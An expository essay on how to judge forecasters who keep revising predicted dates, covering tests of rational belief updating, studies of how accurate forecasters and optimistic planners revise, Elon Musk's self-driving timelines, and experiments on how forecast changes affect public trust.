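The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, check something different, namely whether a forecaster who keeps changing her mind is also becoming more certain. Their test needs a probability *p* for a fixed question, such as whether an event will happen by 2035. They measure two things:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*

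uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when the probability is 50%, and is zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

If a forecast changes from *p* to *q*, its squared change minus its fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). A rational forecaster expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so this difference averages zero.

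Augenblick and Rabin begin with a hypothetical woman, Abigail, who is following an American election. She first gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning. Her estimate rises to 54% and then 78% after two shocking revelations, and falls to 44% after an economic forecast. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21. Her uncertainty, the probability of a Republican win multiplied by the probability of a loss, has risen slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246. She has changed her mind a great deal without becoming more certain, which looks like overreaction.

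Large revisions to a single forecast may not show that the forecaster is irrational, because the rule for how much a rational forecast should move holds only on average, and one forecast can stray far from it. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in a forecast's probability. For a forecast that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, they prove that a rational person's movement exceeds about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. They suspect from simulations that the true limit is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take fifteen swings of thirty percentage points each.

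#### Why a quiet decline looks like under-reaction

Too little movement is even harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years, spread evenly at 5% a year. If it stays away, her probability that it will happen before the deadline falls gently at first and then faster:

| Quiet years | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by the deadline | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 17% | 0% |

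Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. But her yearly revisions are small, so their squares add up to a movement of only 0.03 over the ten years. Although she did everything right, by the rule she seems to have moved about an eighth as much as she should.

The missing movement is in the cases where the event happened. If it happens in the first year, her forecast jumps from 50% to 100%, a movement of 0.25. If it happens in the tenth, her forecast jumps from 9% to 100%, and the total movement is 0.85. The average over all the years in which it might happen is 0.47. Half of such events happen and half don't, and the movement for those that don't is 0.03, so the overall average is 0.25, which matches the rule. A critic who looks only at events that are still pending sees only the forecasts that move little, and will accuse a sound forecaster of revising too little.

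Augenblick and Rabin show that a single run of tiny movements, however long, cannot prove someone irrational unless we know how the news arrives. Their main test therefore pools many forecasts, and as a rule of thumb they want a total movement of at least 3. Forecasts that start at 50% and continue until the question is resolved contribute 0.25 each on average, so reaching 3 takes about a dozen questions.

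#### Dates without probabilities

The test does not work on a series of dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such series can be likely for a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough, even one in which the expected date moves from 2030 to 2045, back to 2030 and then to 2045 again. A forecaster who thinks the event might be centuries away has reason to move her average by decades on modest news.

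A version of the rule applies to a source that also states its uncertainty. The expected sum of squared moves in its expected date equals the expected fall in the variance (the squared standard deviation). If the standard deviation is ten years, the variance is 100, which on average allows for one ten-year move or four five-year moves before the answer is known. If a source claims to know the date to within about a year, its variance is about 1, so a single five-year move, which has a square of 25, is about 25 times the expected total. This test can identify a forecaster who announces a precise date and then replaces it with a precise date far away. It doesn't work for the heavy-tailed forecasts that suit events of unknown difficulty, because their variance is infinite.

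#### What people do in practice

Augenblick and Rabin, in a 2019 manuscript of their paper, applied the test to a forecasting tournament in which more than three thousand people gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, used a nationally representative survey to follow what ordinary people expected to earn, and found that these expectations moved more than five times as much as they should have. So failing the test doesn't mean a source is unusually bad.

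The forecasters Nordhaus studied revised too slowly, while those here revise too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer one way to reconcile these findings. In an experiment and in betting and financial market data, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If this carries over to predicted dates, a source would shift its date too much in response to each month's headlines and too little when a date it was confident in passes without the event. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

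A forecaster who ignores the news can pass the movement test. Someone who says 50% every year until the answer is known, and then 100% or 0%, has a movement of exactly 0.25, which satisfies the rule. The test detects people who react wrongly to the news they take in, but it cannot detect those who take in none, even though they are the more obvious case of a source that is not learning.

### How accurate forecasters revise

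The same tournament provides the best evidence on how good forecasters change their minds. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, ran its part of the tournament from 2011 to 2015 for an American intelligence research agency. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of the project's forecasters. These forecasters worked alone on 481 questions, such as whether a leader would lose power by a given date. Half of the questions were open for less than about three months.

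The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, then measured the person's revision habits on one half and accuracy on the other. This way, they did not explain a forecaster's scores by the same revisions that had produced them. They scored accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the probability the forecaster gave to the wrong answer. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

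| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Frequent updates | Infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Large updates | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, an initial one and one update, and moved by 20 percentage points. The *superforecasters*, the top 2% of each season, later made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points. People who re-entered an old number unchanged tended to be slightly less accurate, though this pattern did not appear in every check.

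Atanasov and colleagues found that advising sources to revise in smaller steps would make their forecasts worse. When they recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20 to 30% larger improved the scores very slightly. People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were already good and needed little correction. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved as they went along. A reader can therefore take small, frequent updates as a sign of skill, but a forecaster who started badly still needs to make a large update.

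Applying this to dates decades away calls for caution, for two reasons. The researchers warn that the results may not hold where news comes rarely and in large pieces, as in drug trials. And the small steps were steps in probability, which can move a date by many years. The forecaster in the previous section thought an event had its best chance in the next five years. After a year without the event, her median date was seven years later than before, but her probability of the event by year 5 had fallen only from 50% to 43%. That drop would have counted as a small update in the tournament.

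### What two or three revisions can show

Superforecasters made about five forecasts on a question that lasted a few months. Public sources rarely make that many in a career. M. King Hubbert published one date for the world peak in oil production and another eighteen years later, and Kenneth Deffeyes published three. Jensen made two main announcements. Chase set eighteen dates but gave no usable probabilities for them.

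With so few predictions, the missed-window test is still mostly reliable if the source was confident. If a source twice gives an 80% chance and misses both times, that result is about 20 times as likely if the true chance was 10% as it is if the source was calibrated. The test provides almost no evidence about a cautious source, which gave low probabilities to begin with.

A single predicted date provides few revisions for Nordhaus's test. Even if news is equally likely to push a date either way, three revisions will all go in the same direction one time in four. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling a forecaster's revisions across several events when each has only a few. This helps with an economist who forecasts inflation every year, but hardly with a preacher who predicts one apocalypse. Pooling revisions from different people who predict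 the same event would test them as a group, but would not show which of them are learning.

The movement test requires a dozen finished forecasts with probabilities, and almost no single public source has that many. So readers usually have to judge a source by the reasons it gave for changing the date, unless it has been confident and wrong several times in a row.

### Reasons that can be checked

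The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists were entitled to protect a theory when a prediction failed, by changing some other assumption. He called the change *progressive* if it led to new predictions and some of them came true, and *degenerating* if it only explained the failure away. The distinction is useful for revised dates because we can apply it to a single revision.

#### Halley's comet

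The return of Halley's comet in 1759 is an example of a date moved later for a reason that others could check. The English astronomer Edmond Halley noticed that the comet of 1682 had appeared before, at intervals of 75 or 76 years. In a memoir that the Royal Society published in 1765, the French astronomer Charles Messier relates that Halley attributed the uneven intervals to the pull of the planets. The comet had passed close to Jupiter in 1681, which would delay its return, so Halley expected it at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. He did not calculate the delay more exactly.

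The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated the return of Halley's Comet with Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute. According to History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley’s Comet*, they worked out the positions of the sun, the comet and Jupiter along the whole orbit. In November 1758 Clairaut announced that this circuit would take about 618 days longer than the last one. Without that delay, the comet would have returned in August 1757, and that month had passed without it. Clairaut predicted that it would reach perihelion, its closest point to the sun, in mid-April 1759. He warned that the small quantities he had neglected "may very possibly make a month's difference", as Messier quotes him in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet*.

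The comet reached perihelion on 13 March. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell gives the predicted day as 13 April, which makes the error exactly a month. Other accounts give 15 April, which would put the error a day or two outside the margin Clairaut had allowed. Either way, the error was about 5% of the delay he had calculated.

A reader could have seen several merits in Clairaut's revision before the comet came back. He named a cause, the pull of the planets, which astronomers already knew from its effect on Saturn's orbit. He calculated how large a delay it would produce, so he could not use it to justify any date he liked. His margin was narrow enough that the prediction could have failed. His date also implied where the comet would be in the sky on a given night, because that depends on when it will round the sun. Messier had been searching for two years with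 a chart of where it ought to first appear, and he found it with that chart on 21 January.

Clairaut also published before the comet was seen. Whewell says that he hurried the work so "that it might appear as a prediction". A farmer near Dresden saw the comet on 25 December, about six weeks after the announcement. If Clairaut had produced the same figure of 618 days the following summer, the calculation would have been just as good, but readers would have had to trust that he had not adjusted it to fit the comet's return.

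#### Reasons that only protect the date

A revision needs more than a new date to be progressive. Joshua Mhlakela's appeal to the Julian calendar also gave a cause, an exact delay and a new date for the rapture. But nobody could check his claim that Jesus follows that calendar except by waiting for the new date, and only the failed prediction had suggested it. Jupiter's pull, by contrast, was known beforehand and had effects on other bodies.

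Some explanations for a missed date don't include a new one. *Forecasting tournaments* describes an *off-on-timing* defence, in which a forecaster in trouble says that the event will still happen eventually. This may be true, but it sets no deadline by which the claim could be judged wrong. A source that uses this defence has withdrawn its dated forecast, and shouldn't get credit for one if the event happens forty years later.

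Good reasons for each revision can also hide a planner's failure to learn from the series. Suppose a project postpones its completion by two years because a supplier went bankrupt, then by two more because of a strike, and then by two more because a part failed in testing. Each cause is real, and anyone can confirm it. Probably none of them will happen again. But after three unforeseen two-year delays, the planner's next date should allow for another, even though she can't yet name its cause. If it doesn't, the next two-year delay is predictable, and her forecast fails Nordhaus's test.

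## Why do forecasters keep setting new dates?

Forecasters keep setting new dates for at least four reasons. Some are honestly optimistic about their own projects, some are protecting a theory they still believe, some gain attention or money from confident dates, and some want to alarm people into acting. Any of these reasons can produce the same list of dates, so a reader needs other evidence to tell them apart.

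| Cause | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Optimism about one's own project | The forecaster plans and spends as if the date were real, while outsiders with the same information name later dates |
| Defence of a belief | The forecaster explains away misses but takes full credit for hits, even with nothing to gain from it |
| Reward for bold dates | The dates get bolder when attention or money depends on them, and more cautious when a wrong date is expensive |
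| A wish to prompt action | The date comes with a demand, and the warning softens once people meet the demand |

### Optimism about one's own project

People often believe that their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it on students at a Canadian university.

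Researchers asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55, and only 30% finished by the date they had given. The researchers also asked for a date that assumed everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by then. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

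In a second study, students predicted when they would finish a piece of schoolwork they planned to do that week. On average they were 74% sure of their dates, but only 37% finished in time. The researchers told some of the students that the study would check their accuracy, and these students' predictions were just as optimistic as the others'. This makes it unlikely that the students were naming early dates to look good.

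The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so a reader could have estimated the finish dates fairly well by adding a few weeks to each prediction.

Buehler and his colleagues tested whether past overruns change later estimates by giving 123 students a one-hour computer exercise, due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group also recalled this, then worked out what date it implied for the exercise and described how they might finish that late. In a further study, other students read about members of the first group and predicted when those members would finish.

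| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who also applied it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Outside observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Recalling the past made almost no difference to the predictions. Students who had just written that they usually finished about a day before a deadline still predicted that they would finish much earlier this time. Only those who had to connect their record to the new task became more realistic. Their errors were as large as before, but were now evenly split between too early and too late. The observers were too pessimistic, so anyone who corrects a forecaster's date by adding a large delay may overcorrect.

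Part of the reason may be how people explain being late. In another of the studies, students attributed their own past delays to temporary and unusual causes more than they did a friend's delays. A student who blames a late essay on a broken printer may see no connection between that delay and the next essay. Buehler and colleagues add that some of these explanations may have been true, since students could have recalled delays that really were exceptional.

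Nobody in these studies missed a date and then had to name another for the same task, so the idea that the planning fallacy also causes resets is an inference, though a reasonable one. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. But the planning fallacy applies only to people who are doing the work, so it doesn't explain the dates set by Kenneth Deffeyes, who made predictions about world oil production, or Leland Jensen, who predicted a nuclear war.

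### Defence of a belief

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasters who had no project of their own to finish. He asked political experts how likely various events were, then asked them about their forecasts again once the outcomes were known. He reported the results in papers from the late 1990s and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

In 1988, for example, he asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. Across the forecasts, experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. Those with the most reason to be surprised by the outcomes remained nearly as confident in their understanding of politics as those with less.

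Tetlock catalogued the defences that mistaken experts used. Some said the conditions attached to their forecast had not been met, or that an outside shock had upset it. Others said they had been right about everything except the timing, or that nobody can predict politics anyway. They also often claimed to have been almost right. For example, someone who had expected the Soviet Union to survive could point out that the 1991 coup against Gorbachev might have saved it if it had succeeded.

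Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, so counting how often experts used them would not prove bias. Better evidence is that experts whose forecasts had succeeded very rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong. If a coup nearly saved the Soviet Union, for example, then those who predicted its collapse were lucky. Experts who were just being careful about near misses would have mentioned them whether their forecasts had succeeded or failed.

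Tetlock also estimated how far the experts should have changed their minds. He divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their views about 59% as much as they should have, and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs changed their views in the wrong direction.

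An invented case shows what those percentages mean. A forecaster is 80% sure of her theory. If it is right, an event has a 90% chance of happening by 2025, and if it is wrong, a 10% chance. The event doesn't happen. The chance that her theory is right should now be

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

A typical fox's confidence in the theory would fall from 80% to about 51%, and a typical hedgehog's to 71%. The hedgehog still thinks the theory is probably right and the event is just late, so naming a new date seems natural.

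The same calculation shows when "right but for the timing" is a fair defence. Suppose she had said at the start that even if her theory was right, the event had only a 40% chance of happening by 2025. After the miss, she should still be 73% sure of the theory. The defence is fair if the theory left the date open and the forecaster said so beforehand, or if the event is visibly under way. Someone who predicted that a company would collapse by the end of 2025 was nearly right if it files for bankruptcy in January 2026. A forecaster who was certain of the date and can't point to any sign of the event can't use this defence, and one who uses it for every miss should also admit when a correct prediction was lucky.

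Experts gain little money or fame by defending an old forecast to a researcher, so such rewards don't easily explain these answers. The experts may still have wanted to look competent.

### Reward for confident dates

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck looked at whether bold predictions get more attention. They collected 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release from their university, Carnegie Mellon, 48 of the predicted dates had passed uneventfully by the end of 2020.

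About 43% of the predictions Rode and Fischbeck studied mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs. Predictions that left it out also had more online search results. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may favour non-scientists because non-scientists sound certain, not because of a bias against science.

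These results are consistent with a reward for certainty, but they don't establish one. Celebrities get more search results than scientists whatever they say, and they may also hedge less. Separating the effects of fame and certainty would require comparing hedged and unhedged predictions by equally famous people. The results also don't show that *near* dates attract more attention than distant ones, which a forecaster would have to believe to keep choosing near dates to get attention.

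The average distance to the predicted date hardly changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 made later. According to the press release, the apocalypse is always about twenty years away. For the field as a whole, the predicted date therefore moved back about one year per year, a slip rate of about 1. But the earlier average comes from only 11 predictions over three decades, and the later predictions came mostly from different people.

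The predictions also vary widely around the average. At least 37 of the 68 later ones had expired by 2020, even if all 11 early ones had too. Unless almost all of those 37 were made around 2000, many were for dates much less than twenty years away, and a minority of distant dates pulls the average up.

Rode and Fischbeck selected apocalyptic claims, many by people who weren't scientists, so the 48 failures don't measure the error rate of climate science. Rode points out that a truly apocalyptic forecast can only be seen to fail, because nobody would be left to record a success. The two researchers also stress that much of the underlying science is solid, and that the weak step in the reasoning is usually the one from a physical change, such as a rise in sea level, to a human disaster.

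### A wish to prompt action

Some of these forecasters may have wanted to change the outcome more than to predict it. One example in the press release is Prince Charles (now King Charles III), who warned repeatedly of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and gave a new date when the old one passed.

A deadline for preventing a disaster is different from a predicted date for the disaster itself. A doctor may tell a patient that he has a year to stop drinking if he wants to save his liver. If the patient is still alive and drinking after a year, the doctor was not necessarily wrong, because the damage may already be irreversible. Similarly, a warning that the world has eight years to prevent collapse isn't refuted just because the world hasn't collapsed by the ninth year. The expiry of the 48 dates therefore proves much less if many of them were deadlines of this kind.

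A doctor can't offer a patient another "last chance" every year. If the damage was supposed to become irreversible after the first deadline, setting a second one implies that the first was wrong, unless something changed in the meantime. A forecaster who extends such a deadline should say what changed.

Someone warning of a disaster can honestly give an early date. If she thinks it has a 10% chance of happening by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060, she may reasonably talk about 2035, since people should prepare for a 10% chance of disaster. It is true that the disaster "could" happen by 2035, though many listeners will take that year as her median estimate, but she is exaggerating for effect if she says it "will". Newspapers may report either claim as "disaster by 2035".

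Other people who issue warnings clearly mean their dates as predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose forecasts of environmental collapse go back to 1970, described them as having "near certainty", though he may also have wanted people to act.

### Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has been predicting dates for self-driving cars since 2013. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers the car but requires most owners to watch the road and be ready to take over. The table lists some of his statements about cars that need no such supervision, made in interviews, talks and meetings with investors.

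| When he spoke | What he predicted | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy | About 2018 |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About the end of 2017 |
| May 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel | About 2019 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving "as a generalized solution" | 2019 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions for driving anywhere without a human | 2020 |
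| January 2021 | A car that drives itself more reliably than a person | 2021 |
| April 2022 | Driving software as good as a human or better | 2022 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | 2023 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised use of private cars in some areas | 2025 |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 |
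| December 2026 | Unsupervised software that works worldwide | 2027 |

None of the predictions for 2025 or earlier came true on time. By early December 2026, the prediction for that year also looked very unlikely to come true, since Tesla's driverless taxis were running only in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. In late 2018 Musk expected full self-driving the next year, and in late 2026 he again expected it the next year. Over those eight years, his predicted date moved back one year for each year that passed, which is a slip rate of 1.

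He did better with specific steps a few months away. In January 2025 he promised that a paid robotaxi service would open in Austin in June, and it did, although with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 he expected production of the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, to start in April. Production started that month but was very slow.

Musk rarely gives probabilities, but he has called himself "confident" or "certain" several times. Even if each of his predictions for 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 meant only a 50% chance, a calibrated forecaster would miss all six just one time in 64. This test is rough because his wording changed between predictions, but it's enough to show that his dates are too early, though not why.

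**Optimism** fits much of the record. He is forecasting his own project, and in 2023 he said that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. In 2024 he said that he tends to be "a little optimistic with time frames". Like the students, he is realistic about his record but still optimistic about the next date.

Tesla is also spending as if it believed Musk. Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026) reports that the company is increasing production of the Cybercab, and that Musk plans to stop making the Cybertruck pickup from mid-2027 to free up capacity. The Cybercab has no pedals, so it is of little use unless the software works. This is good evidence that Musk expects the software to work eventually, but weaker evidence about whether he believes the 2027 date.

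The size of the error is harder to explain. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. In October 2015 Musk predicted about three years, and eleven years later Tesla hadn't finished. His dates are also too early for decisions that other people make. According to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's December 2026 annual meeting, he expected at Davos that January that regulators in Europe and China would approve the supervised version of FSD in February. At the annual meeting, he hoped for both approvals within the month.

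**Belief defence** would show in how Musk explains his misses. He often says that his dates depend on regulators, and MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* records the same caveat for 2027. To his credit, he usually states this condition in advance. But regulation doesn't excuse most of the American misses. His 2020 and 2021 predictions were about what the software would be able to do, which didn't depend on a permit. Rhein-Zeitung notes that Waymo, a sister company of Google, now provides more than 500,000 driverless rides a week in about a dozen US cities, so American regulators do let such cars operate.

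**Reward** fits too. Tesla sold FSD for an upfront payment until February 2026, so buyers were paying partly for what Musk said it would soon do. Some of them own cars with an older computer, which he admitted in April 2026 would never run the unsupervised version. His own pay now depends on FSD as well. One milestone in his pay award is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, and Tesla had 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). That award can't have caused most of the dates in the table, because shareholders approved it only in November 2025.

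A **wish to prompt action** explains little here, at least if that means warning the public. Musk may be using dates to push his engineers, and someone who sets a difficult target to speed up work may not expect to meet it. He described some of his dates as goals. In July 2025, he said Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to half the US population by the end of the year, and added that this was "at least our goal".

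Optimism and reward probably both contribute, but we can't tell from the dates how much each matters, because an optimist and a salesman who doubts the date can both give the same one. Comparing statements made to different audiences helps a little more. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person by the end of that year. By March it had emerged that Tesla had told California's motor vehicle department that FSD was not capable of autonomous driving. Both statements could be sincere, since the first was a prediction and the second described the present, but the company was clearly more cautious with a regulator than Musk was with investors.

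Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, was also more cautious than Musk. In October 2026 he gave investors a target of the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. According to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*, this would apply only to owners who add their cars to Tesla's taxi network, and only in the areas the network already serves. Six weeks later Musk told shareholders he would be "shocked" if the software didn't work everywhere in the world in 2027.

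The best test of the reward explanation would be to see what dates Musk gives when a wrong one costs him money. Investors sued over his statements about self-driving, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism that nobody should rely on.

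## Does changing the date cost a source its audience?

Investors can sue over a missed date, as Tesla's did, but most audiences can only stop listening. In experiments with weather forecasts, changing a forecast usually reduced trust in its source a little, and being wrong reduced it more. These experiments changed the predicted amount of snow, never the date, and people learned the outcome within minutes, so applying the results to a revised date for AGI or the end of the world is an inference.

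### Snow forecasts that changed overnight

Weather forecasters sometimes hesitate to change a forecast because they fear the public will stop trusting them. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they didn't immediately downgrade the warning. Saturday was merely windy, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration.

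In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested whether people trust a forecast less when it changes. In three experiments, psychology students at the University of Washington advised schools whether to close on a Wednesday. In each of 24 rounds, they saw a snow forecast dated Monday and another dated Tuesday, made their choice, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They were told to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. Students lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for keeping it open in heavy snow, and those who kept enough points earned cash.

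The students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale before and after they learned the outcome. The table gives the loss of trust as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 363 | 162 | 158 |
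| Loss from a changed forecast, outcome not yet known | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Loss from a changed forecast, outcome known | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Loss from a wrong forecast | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Changing a forecast probably hurt the forecaster more in the last experiment because the changes mattered more. In the first experiment, some changes were only one inch, and half of them stayed on the same side of the six-inch line. In the last experiment, every change was two inches and crossed the line, so a student who had believed Monday's forecast had to reverse her decision.

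Here are the average trust ratings from the third experiment:

| | Tuesday's forecast proved right | Tuesday's forecast proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Monday's | 3.70 | 3.11 |
| Changed since Monday | 3.21 | 2.89 |

Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency, partly because students trusted a changed forecast that proved right more than an unchanged one that proved wrong. The difference was clear in the first two experiments, but in the third it was small enough (3.21 against 3.11) to be due to chance.

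The forecaster also doesn't know on Tuesday which forecast will prove right. Suppose that either the old number or the new one must be correct, and that the new one has a chance *p* of being correct. From the ratings above, the trust she can expect is

if she changes the forecast: 2.89 + 0.32*p*

if she keeps the old one: 3.70 − 0.59*p*

A forecaster gains more trust by changing her forecast than by keeping it only if *p* is above about 89%. The ratings are too uncertain to take that figure literally, but they suggest that a source that cares only about being trusted will keep an old forecast for too long. This may help explain the slow revisions Nordhaus found among economic forecasters.

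The loss of trust did not build up over repeated changes. Each set of six forecasts carried the name of an invented company, which either always or never changed its forecasts overnight. If students had come to distrust the companies that kept changing, their trust ratings should have fallen from round to round, but they clearly did so in only one set. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change lowered students' trust in the forecast rather than in the company.

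### When a change did no harm

Trust rose slightly when forecasts changed in a later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023). In the experiment, 398 students each completed 130 rounds using lightly edited forecasts from a real snowstorm in the eastern United States. Each extra inch of difference between the two forecasts reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 8%, while each extra inch of error raised those odds by about 15%.

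The difference has several possible explanations. Most of the changes were upward, and in 72% of those rounds even more snow fell than Tuesday's forecast had said, so the change was at least in the right direction. Fewer changes crossed the six-inch line. Students may also have read a change as an honest sign of uncertainty, since they expected a wider range of outcomes after a large one. The data can't separate these explanations. But trust also rose slightly before students knew the outcome, so seeing the change confirmed can't be the whole reason, unless they had learned from earlier rounds to expect it.

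Half the students also saw a probability, such as a 30% chance of six inches or more. These students trusted the forecasts more than the others did and lost less trust after errors. Adding probabilities had made no difference in the first of the 2020 experiments, where heavy snow fell half the time whatever the stated chance. In 2023 the probabilities roughly matched how often heavy snow fell. Stating uncertainty therefore seems to help a source when its probabilities are calibrated and the audience sees enough outcomes to notice.

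A changed forecast can also make people more careful. In the second of the 2020 experiments, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, students chose to close schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed since Monday and 9% if it had not.

### Expecting the next revision

People often expect a forecast that has moved once to keep moving the same way, which psychologists call the *trend effect*. In one experiment, 62 students in Oslo read about a climate scientist who had predicted how far the sea would rise by 2100. Some read that she had raised her forecast from 20 to 40 centimetres, and others that she had lowered it from 60 to 40. When asked what she would predict in ten years' time, the first group guessed 50 centimetres on average and the second guessed 37.

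Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *When probabilities change*, found that the effect persisted when people thought about reasons for the revision, and even when the two forecasts came from different experts. It disappeared when the forecasts changed direction, as when a chance of 70% fell to 60% and then returned to 70%.

People are wrong to extrapolate like this if the scientist has already used all her evidence, because only news she can't foresee will change her next forecast, and that news could move the date either way.

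Extrapolating makes more sense with forecasters who revise too slowly, since their next revision tends to go in the same direction as the last. But this can't fully explain the trend effect, because in another experiment 68% of people continued the trend when a computer model had made the forecasts, compared with 73% when a scientist had.

A reader who expects a predicted date to slip again will often be right, because the date moves later simply as time passes without the event. The trend effect misleads more when a date has just moved earlier. Suppose a forecaster moves her date from 2035 to 2031. A reader who follows the trend expects 2027 next, but if she has used all her evidence and a year passes without news, her next date should be slightly later than 2031.

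The trend effect hardly appeared in the snow experiments. In the two where Burgeno and Joslyn checked for it, only 4 to 12% of students' estimates went beyond Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the change. The students mostly relied on Tuesday's number. But they were estimating the snow itself, while the students in Oslo were guessing what an expert would say next. People may expect a forecaster's opinion to keep moving in the same direction without adjusting their own estimate of the event to match.

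A revision can still hurt a forecaster's reputation if it moves away from what actually happens. Hohle and Teigen asked people to judge forecasts of an event that then happened. Participants rated a forecast that had dropped from 50% to 40% as less accurate than a single forecast of 40%. This is unfair, because both forecasts ended at 40% and the revised one had started closer to the truth. By the same logic, a forecaster who postpones a date shortly before the event happens may look worse than one who had named the later date all along.

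### Does explaining a revision help?

The experiments give limited support to the view that revising a forecast signals incompetence. Some people think a source can protect its audience's trust by revising openly and explaining why, but the experiments have largely not tested this.

The best evidence for the first view comes from Falk and Zimmermann (2017), who, as Burgeno and Joslyn report, found that people treat consistency between two estimates from one source as a sign of skill. If this were the main reason that changes reduce trust, they should reduce it most before the outcome is known, when people have little else to judge by. But in all three of the 2020 experiments, changes reduced trust less before the outcome was known than after. Perhaps students who saw Tuesday's changed forecast prove right could also see that Monday's had been wrong, and reacted to that error as much as to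 the change.

The snow experiments can't show whether an explanation helps, because the forecasts changed without one. Burgeno and Joslyn say future studies should test whether it matters if a change comes from unpredictable weather or from a forecaster's lack of skill. When Hohle and Teigen had people consider reasons for a revision, their expectation of the next forecast persisted, but that is not the same as trust.

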